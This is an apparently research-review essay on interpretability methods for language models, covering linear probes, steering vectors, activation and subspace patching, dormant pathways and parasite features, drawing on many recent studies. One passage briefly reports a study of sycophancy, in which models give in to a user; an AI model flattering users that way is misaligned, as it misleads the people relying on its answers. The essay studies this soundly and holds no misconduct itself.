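Some edits don't change the answer even though a probe can read the relevant information almost perfectly from the edited state. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, separates three properties that researchers often treat as one. Information is decodable if a linear probe can estimate it from a hidden state. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still works when the researcher alters the input to change the true value. A probe for the target's position could fail this test if the target was always a red mug in training and the probe had only learned to find the mug. Information is steerable if shifting the state until the probe reads a new value makes the model act as if that value were true.

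A little algebra shows why the first property doesn't imply the last. Let the probe's reading be w·h + b. The smallest edit that changes the reading by δ adds δw/(w·w) to the hidden state. For small δ, the answer margin then changes by about

δ (g·w)/(w·w)

where g is the gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden state. The probe's accuracy doesn't appear in this expression. Suppose a state contains two numbers that are both +1 when the answer is yes and −1 when it is no. If the probe reads the first number and the later layers read the second, the probe is always right, but editing along its direction does nothing. Copying the whole state still flips the answer.

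The gap also appears during training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found that information mostly became readable before edits along the reading direction affected the output, and that this delay did not shrink in larger models.

### Four reasons an edit can fail

The simplest explanation is that the model doesn't use the information to answer the question. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested this with an effect from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fallen share they haven't sold, than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett used 756 pairs of prompts to build a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished settled outcomes from open ones, including in new prompts. They then steered the model while it chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. Whether they added or subtracted the direction, the median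 change in the wager was zero and the average wager rose slightly.

When the model instead had to name the outcome's status, a similar direction had a small bidirectional effect. The model chose "realized" for 14.0% of prompts without steering, 19.8% with the direction added and 12.0% with it subtracted. So the model may represent the status without using it to pick a wager. However, the effect on the direct question was so weak that the direction may just capture the status poorly.

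A model can also encode the right information but follow a competing cue. In "Tom promised Ann to leave", Tom is the one leaving, but in "Tom persuaded Ann to leave", Ann is. Choosing the name nearest to "leave" gives the right answer only with "persuaded". *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that models' answers fit this shortcut even where probes recover the right structure, and that models with 14 billion parameters still fail on sentences with verbs like "promised".

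Alternatively, the model may use the information in a form that the chosen direction misses. For example, the probe from which Jang and colleagues removed the expression subspace had mixed the judgment with how to phrase the reply. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that giving in to a user and agreeing on the facts occupied different subspaces, but a vector computed from both could not target one without the other. But choosing a different direction doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of turning a readable correctness signal into an intervention, and none consistently improved the answers in its small tests.

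The edit may also come too late or at the wrong position. Once an attention head has copied a judgment to the last token, changing the judgment at its source does not change the copy. Finally, other positions or components may hold copies of the original information and restore the answer. In Quirke's head tests, a transferred head output similarly had to compete with an instruction that other heads could still read.

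These explanations predict different results for a full-state patch at the place where the one-direction edit failed.

| Why the one-direction edit fails | Full-state patch at the same place | Edit that should work |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use the information | works only if the state also holds something the model uses | none that changes only this information |
| The direction misses the form the model uses | works | a different direction, or several |
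| The edit is too late or at the wrong position | little or no effect | the same edit earlier or elsewhere |
| Other copies restore the answer | little or partial effect | an edit to all the copies |

If a full-state patch works where a single direction fails, the result therefore fits either of the first two rows. The full state may contain the finished answer, which would flip the output whether or not the model uses what the probe reads. Patching everything except the component along the probe's direction could distinguish the two. If that patch worked just as well, the model wouldn't need that component.

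### Near-perfect probes and answers at chance

Ding and Zhang used 80 questions in which the prompt's evidence contradicts common sense, for instance by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. In nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a probe at the last token was at least 96.9% accurate. The models' own Yes or No answers were right for 35% to 53% of the questions. The gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy was about as wide in the largest model as in most of the smaller ones.

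Different thresholds may explain part of this gap. Training fits the probe's threshold to the data, whereas the model's answer changes only when its margin crosses zero. If the margin for Yes is +3 when the right answer is yes and +1 when it is no, the model always answers Yes, although its margin separates the two cases perfectly. Two of the nine models did answer Yes to every question, so their accuracy of 0.475 is the share of questions for which Yes was right. Computing the AUROC of the margin would show how well the output already distinguishes the two cases.

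The probe may also have learned to detect which way round the question was asked, which is easier than detecting the answer. It was trained on pairs of questions, one asking whether A causes B and the other whether B causes A, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its label partly coincides with the question's format. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4 on questions that agreed with common sense. Layer 4 is early for the model to have drawn a conclusion from the evidence in the prompt, but it could already represent the direction of the question.

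They also wrote stricter questions that separate direct causes from common causes and correlations. On these best-controlled questions, the probe in Qwen2.5-14B and the model's Yes and No answers were both always right, so there was no gap between them.

### Edits after the last block

For the causal tests, Ding and Zhang edited the last token's state at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. This is the last of the model's 28 layers, which are numbered from 0, so only the final rescaling and the unembedding follow the edit. No later layer can restore the original answer from other copies of the information. But an edit here can't show whether the model used the information at an earlier layer, such as layer 8, where the probe was most accurate.

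The researchers first took 30 pairs of prompts with cause and effect exchanged, and removed the direction along which such pairs differed most. This reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how much the paired prompts' next-token probabilities differ, by 96%. Removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the direction does affect the output. However, a large drop was likely because the edit makes two states more alike just before the model turns them into probabilities. KL divergence also grows roughly with the square of small differences, so a 96% drop corresponds to a difference about 80% smaller. Because KL divergence covers every possible next token, the drop doesn't show that the direction separates Yes from No.

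They then set the component along this direction to a fixed value for every question. Accuracy stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, but accuracy is a poor measure here because about half of the right answers were Yes. Shifting every answer toward Yes would correct some answers and make others wrong.

The share of Yes answers is more informative. It rose from 67.5% to 71.3% with the strongest upward push, and on common-sense questions it fell from 63.7% to 61.3% with the strongest downward push. These changes, of three and two questions out of 80 respectively, could be chance or a weak bidirectional effect. Erasing removed a component of about 25 units, whereas the strongest pushes moved it by only about 10. Ding and Zhang treat the result as inconclusive, and it does not prove that the direction has no influence on the answer.

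The full-state patch looks much more successful. It replaces the last token's state with one from a common-sense question that the model answered correctly. On 42 questions that the model had answered incorrectly, the patch corrected 24, or 57%.

Because the state is copied after the final layer, the patched run gives the donor's answer. The researchers matched nearly all donors to recipients by type of causal structure, but not by answer. So 24 donors happened to have the answer the recipient needed, and 18 had the other one. A control with states from other questions corrected 13, again because those states already produced the needed answer. None of this shows that the model contained the correct answer to the recipient's question but failed to output it.

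Adding the average difference between donors and recipients corrected only eight answers. Ding and Zhang suggest that the effective information is specific to each question. A simpler explanation is that a single vector pushes every margin in the same direction, so it can correct wrong No answers or wrong Yes answers, but not both.

These experiments rule out only the last explanation in the table, restoration by other copies. The model may not use the direction to choose between Yes and No, it may use the information in another form, or the relevant computation may be finished by layer 27.

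### Twelve tokens at the end of a long chain of reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, edited the model well before the output. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, navigate a small grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step, the model reasoned in writing and then chose to move up, down, left or right. Before the model began reasoning, probes could identify with 100% accuracy on unseen states whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The model still made poor moves. In three examples, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction.

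The researchers tracked each decision by stopping the reasoning at many points and making the model choose a move. The model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers then edited the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens before a forced choice.

| Edit to the 12 tokens | Moves redirected as intended |
|---|---|
| Add a direction associated with a move | 3.6% |
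| Add a random direction of equal length | 3.6% |
| Replace a low-dimensional subspace with the donor's | 0% |
| Replace the whole states with the donor's, best layer | 20.8% |

The full patch changed 25.0% of moves, and five in six of these changes were to the donor's move. If the patch had only disrupted the model and the changes had spread evenly over the other three moves, about one in three would have matched the donor's move. The patched states therefore seem to carry some information about which move to make. The figures match 6 changes in 24 cases, 5 of them to the donor's move, so the sample may have been small, and taking the best layer overstates the effect.

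This success shows that the 12 states influence the move, but not that the model uses the information the probe read from them. The probe measured decisiveness, meaning how strongly the model favoured one move over the rest. A model can be equally decisive about "up" and "left", so the probe's success gave no reason to expect control over which move the model chose. The direction used for steering was associated with particular moves, but Okcu and colleagues had no direction known to work in this model that they could use to check their method.

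Replacing the written reasoning changed the answer much more than the patch did. When the researchers paired one decision's prompt with reasoning from another, the model gave the move favoured by the new reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the original move. New text changes the states at every reasoning token and in every layer, whereas the patch changed only 12 positions at a single layer. The model had typically written another 524 tokens after its preference settled, and the final position could still attend to most of them. Copies of the original decision in those tokens may have limited the patch's effect. Patching all the tokens written since the preference settled would test this.

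The subspace result could also arise if the direction doesn't capture the information in the form the model uses. Okcu and colleagues therefore conclude only that their targeted edits didn't control the move, not that the model doesn't use the information.

### Exchanging states between two versions of a model

Patching can also move states between two versions of one model that read the same prompt, to trace what training changed rather than what differs between two questions. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applied this to models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. The models had to judge whether a human or an AI wrote German texts.

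Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not. Separation was measured by d′, which is 0 for guessing, 1 when the AUROC is about 0.76, and negative when the margin ranks the texts the wrong way round. For short chat messages, the probes had a median d′ of 1.35, while the answers of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B had a d′ of −0.81. A badly placed threshold can't explain a negative value, because moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking.

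The table shows d′ for the answers of Apertus 1.5 8B on 238 textbook summaries, before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies. Laubrock replaced one version's states at layer 16 of 32 with the other's.

| Version receiving the states | Unpatched | States of the text replaced | States after the text replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
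| After fine-tuning | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

The difference between the versions transferred with the states at the question and answer cue that followed the text, not with the states of the text itself. OLMo 2 7B showed the same pattern. Replacing the question and cue states raised the fine-tuned version's score from −0.50 to 0.04 and lowered the earlier version's from −0.12 to −0.61. Some patched models scored outside the range of both versions, so mixing states from the two versions can itself affect the score.

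Early layers were an exception in Apertus. Up to layer 12, the text's own states carried part of the difference, often between a quarter and a half, but from layer 14 onwards they carried none. In OLMo 2, the text's states had no effect at any tested layer, although the instruction before the text carried a third to a half of the difference at some early layers.

A second task produced a larger exception. The models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes identified the true ones perfectly in both models before fine-tuning, but OLMo 2's answers had a d′ of only 0.80 and those of Apertus ranked the statements the wrong way round. Fine-tuning largely or fully corrected both. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's fine-tuned states into the earlier version transferred this share of the improvement:

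| Layer | Share transferred |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 12 | 82% |
| 14 | 67% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 20 and later | 0% |

In Apertus and two Gemma models, the largest share was between 19% and 45%.

By layer 20, the later positions already contain information from the recipient's own version of the statement, so replacing the statement's states no longer changes the answer. This explains the fall from 82% to zero. The same problem affects the authorship result at layer 16. Laubrock notes that a missing effect there doesn't make the text's states irrelevant, and a patch after the text also transfers any information those positions already contain from it. Replacing the text's states at every layer up to a chosen depth would separate their contribution from that of the later positions better than replacing them at one layer.

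A small training experiment suggests that the model's original problem with authorship lay largely in how it used the information. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts among 20,000 ordinary conversations. The d′ of its answers on other newspaper texts reached 2.18, compared with −0.06 after training with random labels, while probe results at the text positions changed little. So the information was in a form that the model could learn to use.

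On chat messages, however, the same training lowered d′ to −0.58. A probe trained on news also ranked the chats backwards, because the features that mark AI writing differ between the two genres. Below-chance answers may therefore come from applying the wrong cues, even if no single authorship signal was reversed.

Steering also moved the answer the wrong way in some tests. Laubrock added the average difference between AI and human texts at the last token. In six of 17 tests, this moved the margin more than control directions did, and each time a push towards "AI" made the model more likely to answer "human". This is weak evidence about the cause, because the last token's state already reflects the model's answer, so the average difference between the two kinds of text includes their difference in answers. But it shows that a direction can reliably move the answer opposite to its label. A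 test that tried only one sign and looked only for the intended effect would record this as a failure.

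## What a successful patch shows about where a decision is made

If a patch at layer 20 turns a No into a Yes, it is tempting to conclude that the model makes its decision at layer 20. This localisation claim depends on four premises about the patched site, which may be a hidden state or a component such as an attention head:

1. Patching the site moves the answer towards the donor's.
2. The movement is specific to the decision, and doesn't come from the size of the disturbance, the answer symbol or the donor's general context.
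3. The patched run reaches its answer by the route that the model normally uses.
4. No other site does the same job.

Recovery scores measure whether patching changes the answer, and controls such as same-operation donors test whether the change is specific. Far fewer experiments check how the patch affects the answer or look for other sites where the decision could be made.

Even specificity is hard to establish. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons that affected how Qwen3-0.6B answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the margin for the right letter by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for rephrased and new questions. But replacing their values with those from another capital question changed almost nothing, even when that question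 had a different right letter, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model needed this nearly constant input to answer well, but there was no sign that it carried information about the right answer.

### Computed or carried

A decision can be patched at any site along its path through the network, so the last premise can rule out only other paths, not earlier or later sites on the same path. A site whose inputs already contain the decision only passes on what the model computed earlier, yet it can still satisfy all four premises. A site computes the decision if its inputs contain the information needed for the decision but not the decision itself, and its output contains the decision.

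Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates on the combination. Patching only that neuron's activation into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", although the head and the word "Peace" both contributed to the activation. Patching any later component that only passed on the neuron's output would work just as well.

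For the river questions, two pairs of prompts can separate the decision from the information used to make it. The Danube is longer than the Rhine but shorter than the Volga, and the Thames is shorter than all three.

| Donor question | Recipient question | Answer before the patch | If the verdict moved | If the first river moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the Danube longer than the Rhine? (yes) | Is the Thames longer than the Volga? | No | Yes | No |
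| Is the Danube longer than the Volga? (no) | Is the Thames longer than the Rhine? | No | No | Yes |

Patching in a finished verdict changes only the first answer, while patching in information about the river changes only the second. The model makes the comparison somewhere between the sites where a patch changes only the second answer and the sites where it changes only the first.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe path patching, which changes what one later component receives from the patched site and leaves everything else unchanged. It can show whether a site affects the output directly or through a particular later head.

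The position that carries a decision can change as the model runs. Wong and colleagues could read the winning option at the end of the option list less well in late layers than in middle layers. They suggest that attention heads had by then copied it towards the answer position, so it no longer had to be kept at the end of the list.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't seem to store it

Attempts to change facts by editing a model's weights gave an early reason for caution about localisation. Meng and colleagues had used patching to choose which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that choice on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact and layer, they measured how well restoring the MLP outputs around that layer recovered the right answer after noise had disrupted it. They also measured how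 well editing that layer's weights replaced the fact with a false one.

The patching results barely helped predict where an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%. This is partly because edits succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, which left little for the patching results to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Success varied more in these tests, but the patching results still explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer alone.

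They concluded that patching finds where a model carries a fact, but that this may not be the best place to intervene to change it. An intervention can evidently succeed at a layer that has no special role in the model's ordinary processing, so a successful intervention may not show where the model carries the fact either.

### A pathway that is normally dormant

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a subspace patch can succeed by a route that the model never uses. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

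h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The number h₁ also equals x but is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The number h₂ is dormant, meaning it is always 0 in ordinary runs but would affect the output if it changed. Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5.

| Part patched | Hidden state after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
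| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The direction in the third row lies halfway between h₁ and h₂. The donor and recipient differ along it only because of h₁, but moving the state along it also changes h₂, which the output depends on. The patch therefore gets a perfect recovery score without changing h₃. Copying h₁ and h₂ in full reveals the problem. The donor's real value of h₂ is 0, so the output stays at 1.

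Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, using sentences in which, for example, John gives a book to Mary. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name-copying heads use this signal to find the other name. The donor prompt listed the same two names in the opposite order, so both prompts had the same right answer. A patch that transferred the signal would therefore make the model give the wrong name, which it could not have copied from the donor's answer.

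They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Earlier work had found that this MLP was unimportant for the task. The table gives the share of the original margin that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Part patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
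|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. The learned MLP direction depended heavily on those dimensions, and patching the whole MLP vector had no effect in the intended direction. Makelov and colleagues could even find a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so a direction that works there may not reflect anything the model has learned. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component. To test the direction they found there, they instead removed the part that doesn't affect the three main name-copying heads, and the patch still worked.

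Dormant pathways could also explain the editing results. Makelov and colleagues showed that the standard weight edit is often close to an intervention along one direction in an MLP. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's success fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. An edit can therefore work in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

### Is a dormant pathway an illusion?

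Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They argue that hidden states naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation will often include some of these directions too.

The toy network illustrates this. The genuine direction, the one for h₃, is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8, so the genuine direction keeps only 20% of its effect and appears to fail the test. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40%. But a subspace patch uses a vector of length 1, and if the remainders are rescaled to that length, both directions keep their full effect. The test can't distinguish genuine directions from misleading ones in the toy network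 because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. GPT-2's MLP has hundreds, so the example doesn't undermine the test in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this signal, so a component that removes nearly half the margin matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone. Another criticism is that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in their fact experiments on a single pair of facts, so it may only learn to return the donor's answer.

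Whether or not the effect is called an "illusion", replacing the MLP's entire activation with the donor's did not move the answer as intended, so the MLP is not where the model normally gets the order of the names. The two papers agree on this in practice, since Wu and colleagues' own search produced the predicted name about 4% of the time in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. The MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two components that communicate.

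The residual stream direction passes the test, but it may only carry a signal produced elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found that patching succeeded 11% of the time just before layer 8 and 69% just after it. Most of the increase came from attention, which could have brought the signal from another position. When they searched 16 earlier tokens together, patching succeeded only 3% of the time, which they take as evidence that the signal first appears at layer 8. But they searched for a single direction, and the information may have had a different form at those tokens.

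### Parasite features

A patch can also link two directions that the model does use, but for different purposes. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call the result a parasite feature. They studied distributed alignment search, the method with which Mueller and colleagues moved an option's place. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. With a linear transformation and one patched coordinate, the edit is

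h_new = h + (a·h_donor − a·h_recipient) b

where a is the direction that the patch reads, b is the direction along which it changes the state, and a·b = 1. In an ordinary subspace patch, a and b are the same direction. A more flexible transformation lets them differ. If a distinguishes "man" from "woman" and b mainly changes whether the next verb is singular or plural, patching from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" makes "are" more likely than "is". The patch creates a link from gender to verb number that English doesn't have and a competent model has no reason to use.

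Sutter and colleagues trained such a patch in Pythia-1B, and it worked on new sentences. They then tested the carried one in two-digit addition, a feature researchers had seriously proposed. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so a one carries over to the tens. Patching in "no carry" should change the answer to 81. In Llama-3.1-8B, patches with a = b couldn't do this reliably, but a slightly more flexible transformation could.

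Several checks suggest that this was a parasite feature. The learned plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one along one diagonal, but moving the state along that diagonal did not change the answer, while moving it along the perpendicular one did. For a genuine link, from a subject's grammatical number to its verb's, the two directions could be aligned. Removing the plane lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other components might have compensated. The search could also link the carry to changes in the answer of amounts other than 10, which have nothing to do with carrying.

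*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) lists checks against over-interpreting a learned subspace. The subspace should outperform random ones, affect one behaviour while a different subspace affects another, and transfer to other types of prompt. These checks help guard against overfitting, but a parasite feature could still transfer if both of its directions exist in the new prompts. Comparing the directions that separate the inputs with those that move the output is a more direct test.

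A subspace the model really uses to reach its decision may also carry something other than its name suggests. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) found an "arithmetic truth" subspace in three models verifying arithmetic, and interventions in it could turn wrong answers into right ones. But on new examples, a probe could read the model's own prediction from the subspace perfectly and the actual truth only at chance. Because there were only two possible verdicts, flipping a wrong one always corrected it, so the interventions could succeed without any information about the truth.

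The subspace may well be a decision signal, since it matches the model's answers, but the label "truth" was wrong. The paper also reports that when the models reasoned in writing, they avoided their errors by bypassing the subspace. Its role in the decision therefore depends on the prompt, which Heimersheim and Nanda warn is true of patching results in general.

### Other components that can produce the same answer

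A different kind of evidence challenges the premise that no other site does the same job. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of connections between GPT-2's components that could complete the sentences about Mary and John on their own. After finding one set, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two resulting sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each produced the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two sets combined.

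Another solution needed only three connections, and whichever one the researchers removed, the search found a good alternative. Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the task are active at the same time in normal operation, unlike backup heads.

The experiments show that many subnetworks can do the task, but not that GPT-2 normally uses them all. The researchers tested each set with about 96% of the connections switched off, unlike in an ordinary run. When they removed only the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though 93% of the second set's connections were still present. A fully independent mechanism should still have worked. The few shared connections may be essential to both sets, or the rest of the network may interfere with the second set when the first is missing.

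Yavuz tested every combination within a much smaller group. The recipient prompt might ask "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar), while the donor prompt asks only for the main character (Simba). For each such pair, Yavuz chose the 12 MLP neurons whose donor values most reduced the margin for the recipient's answer over the donor's, then patched all 4,096 subsets of them at the last token.

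In three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the full group flipped the margin in 28 of 32 cases, and random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the initial margin was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data.

Two separate subsets of neurons could belong to the same mechanism. The neurons' effects were close to additive. If the margin is 2 and each of 12 neurons lowers it by 0.5, any five can flip the answer, so two sets can do it without overlapping. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The result counts against locating the decision in one particular set of neurons, but all the neurons acted at the last token, and that position might still be indispensable.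 The donor's answer was also "Simba", so the patch may have copied a finished answer instead of stopping the model after the first step of its reasoning.

### Many steering vectors with the same effect

Shifting one answer margin with a steering vector is also weak evidence of which vector the model itself uses, partly because of geometry. A small push along a steering vector v changes the margin only through the component of v along the margin's gradient. Adding any vector perpendicular to that gradient to v leaves the effect unchanged, and a 4,096-dimensional space has 4,095 independent directions for such vectors.

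*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) proves a stronger version for all the logits together. Adding αv to the hidden state changes the logits by about αJv, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the hidden state. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

The proof requires a direction v₀ that J sends to zero, and such a direction may not exist. A model has more logits than hidden dimensions, so J may not send any direction exactly to zero. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and v₀ would have to work for all of them. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that all later components ignored. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have almost no effect, but they estimated this from how hidden states vary, not from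 J, and acknowledge they did not verify the connection.

In experiments on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as formality and politeness barely changed the trait scores that classifiers gave the replies. The average difference was about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. Vectors that were roughly interchangeable for the trait still had different effects on the output as a whole, since adding perpendicular vectors of matching length moved the next-token logits 54% to 105% as far as the original steering had.

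*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026), an abstract that presents the same argument, proposes assumptions that could make the vector unique, including sparsity and consistency across layers and environments. Even without these assumptions, testing on more prompts and answer formats narrows the set of possible vectors, because each one has its own gradient and so adds a condition that v must meet. Far fewer vectors work in ten formats than in one, but working in all ten doesn't prove that a vector is one the model normally uses.

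### What follows from a successful transfer

Suppose a patch from a prompt with lettered options is applied to a prompt with numbered options, and the model answers with the digit that labels the donor's choice in the recipient prompt. The donor prompt contained no digits, so a later step must have converted the transferred choice into one. The patched site therefore comes before the format-specific step, at least along the path the patch used. This agrees with the evidence that models choose an option early and retrieve its letter late, and that steering directions track the judgment more closely near the middle of the network.

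A successful patch shows only the latest point at which the model could have made the decision. In the donor run, the model computed the choice at or before the patched site, but it may have done so many layers earlier and at another position. Finding the earliest possible point requires a test that distinguishes the decision from the information used to make it.

The two formats also need to be different enough. "Yes" and "True" have related meanings, so a direction that promotes one word may promote the other without any later conversion. This makes transfer from "Yes" to "True" weaker evidence than transfer to a format in which "No" or "B" expresses the same judgment. Because parasite features can transfer, success in a new format doesn't show that the patched run used the model's usual computation.

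### Four explanations for a failed transfer

A failed transfer is harder to interpret. The patched signal may be symbol-bound, meaning that it favours the letter A rather than the judgment A stood for. The signal may also be independent of format, but the model may read it from a different position in the new format. The patched state may not fit the new prompt, so that later layers can't process it properly. Or the test may be weak, for instance because the model's margins barely respond to the question in the new format or there are too few prompts.

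A native patch, in which donor and recipient both use the new format, is a helpful control. Each row of the table gives an experiment that distinguishes between two of the explanations, assuming one of them is right.

| Explanations to separate | Experiment | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol-bound or different position | Keep the original format and reassign its symbols | Symbol-bound: the answer follows the old symbol. Different position: it follows the judgment |
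| Symbol-bound or unnatural state | Scale down the edit in the new format and track the old symbol and the intended answer separately | Symbol-bound: only the old symbol gains. Unnatural state: the intended answer starts to gain as the edit shrinks |
| Symbol-bound or weak test | Make a native patch at the same site | Symbol-bound: the answer moves. Weak test: little or no movement |
| Different position or unnatural state | Make a native patch at the same site | Different position: little or no movement. Unnatural state: the answer moves |
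| Different position or weak test | Make native patches at every position, leaving out the last layers | Different position: another position has a clear effect. Weak test: none does |
| Unnatural state or weak test | Patch from the old format with a donor that expresses the recipient's own judgment | Unnatural state: the patch disrupts the answer. Weak test: the answer stays about the same |

The native patch appears in several rows because it tests whether anything at the chosen site can change the answer in the new format. If it can, the site influences the answer and the test is sensitive enough to detect that, so a failed transfer must have another explanation. Either the signal is tied to particular answer symbols or the patch put the model in an unnatural state. If the native patch also fails, the failed transfer is not evidence about whether the original signal was independent of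 format.

A native patch between two digit prompts, using the same directions, would help explain why Muratore and Mathis's patch of an option's place transferred poorly from capital letters into digits. The model could answer the digit questions, and the same directions had worked when the donor prompt used digits, so the failure is unlikely to come from an inability to use digits or from a signal tied to particular symbols. If the native patch worked, the likely problem would be how the state from the lettered prompt fits into the digit prompt. If it failed, the model probably reads the choice from other directions or another position when the options have digits.
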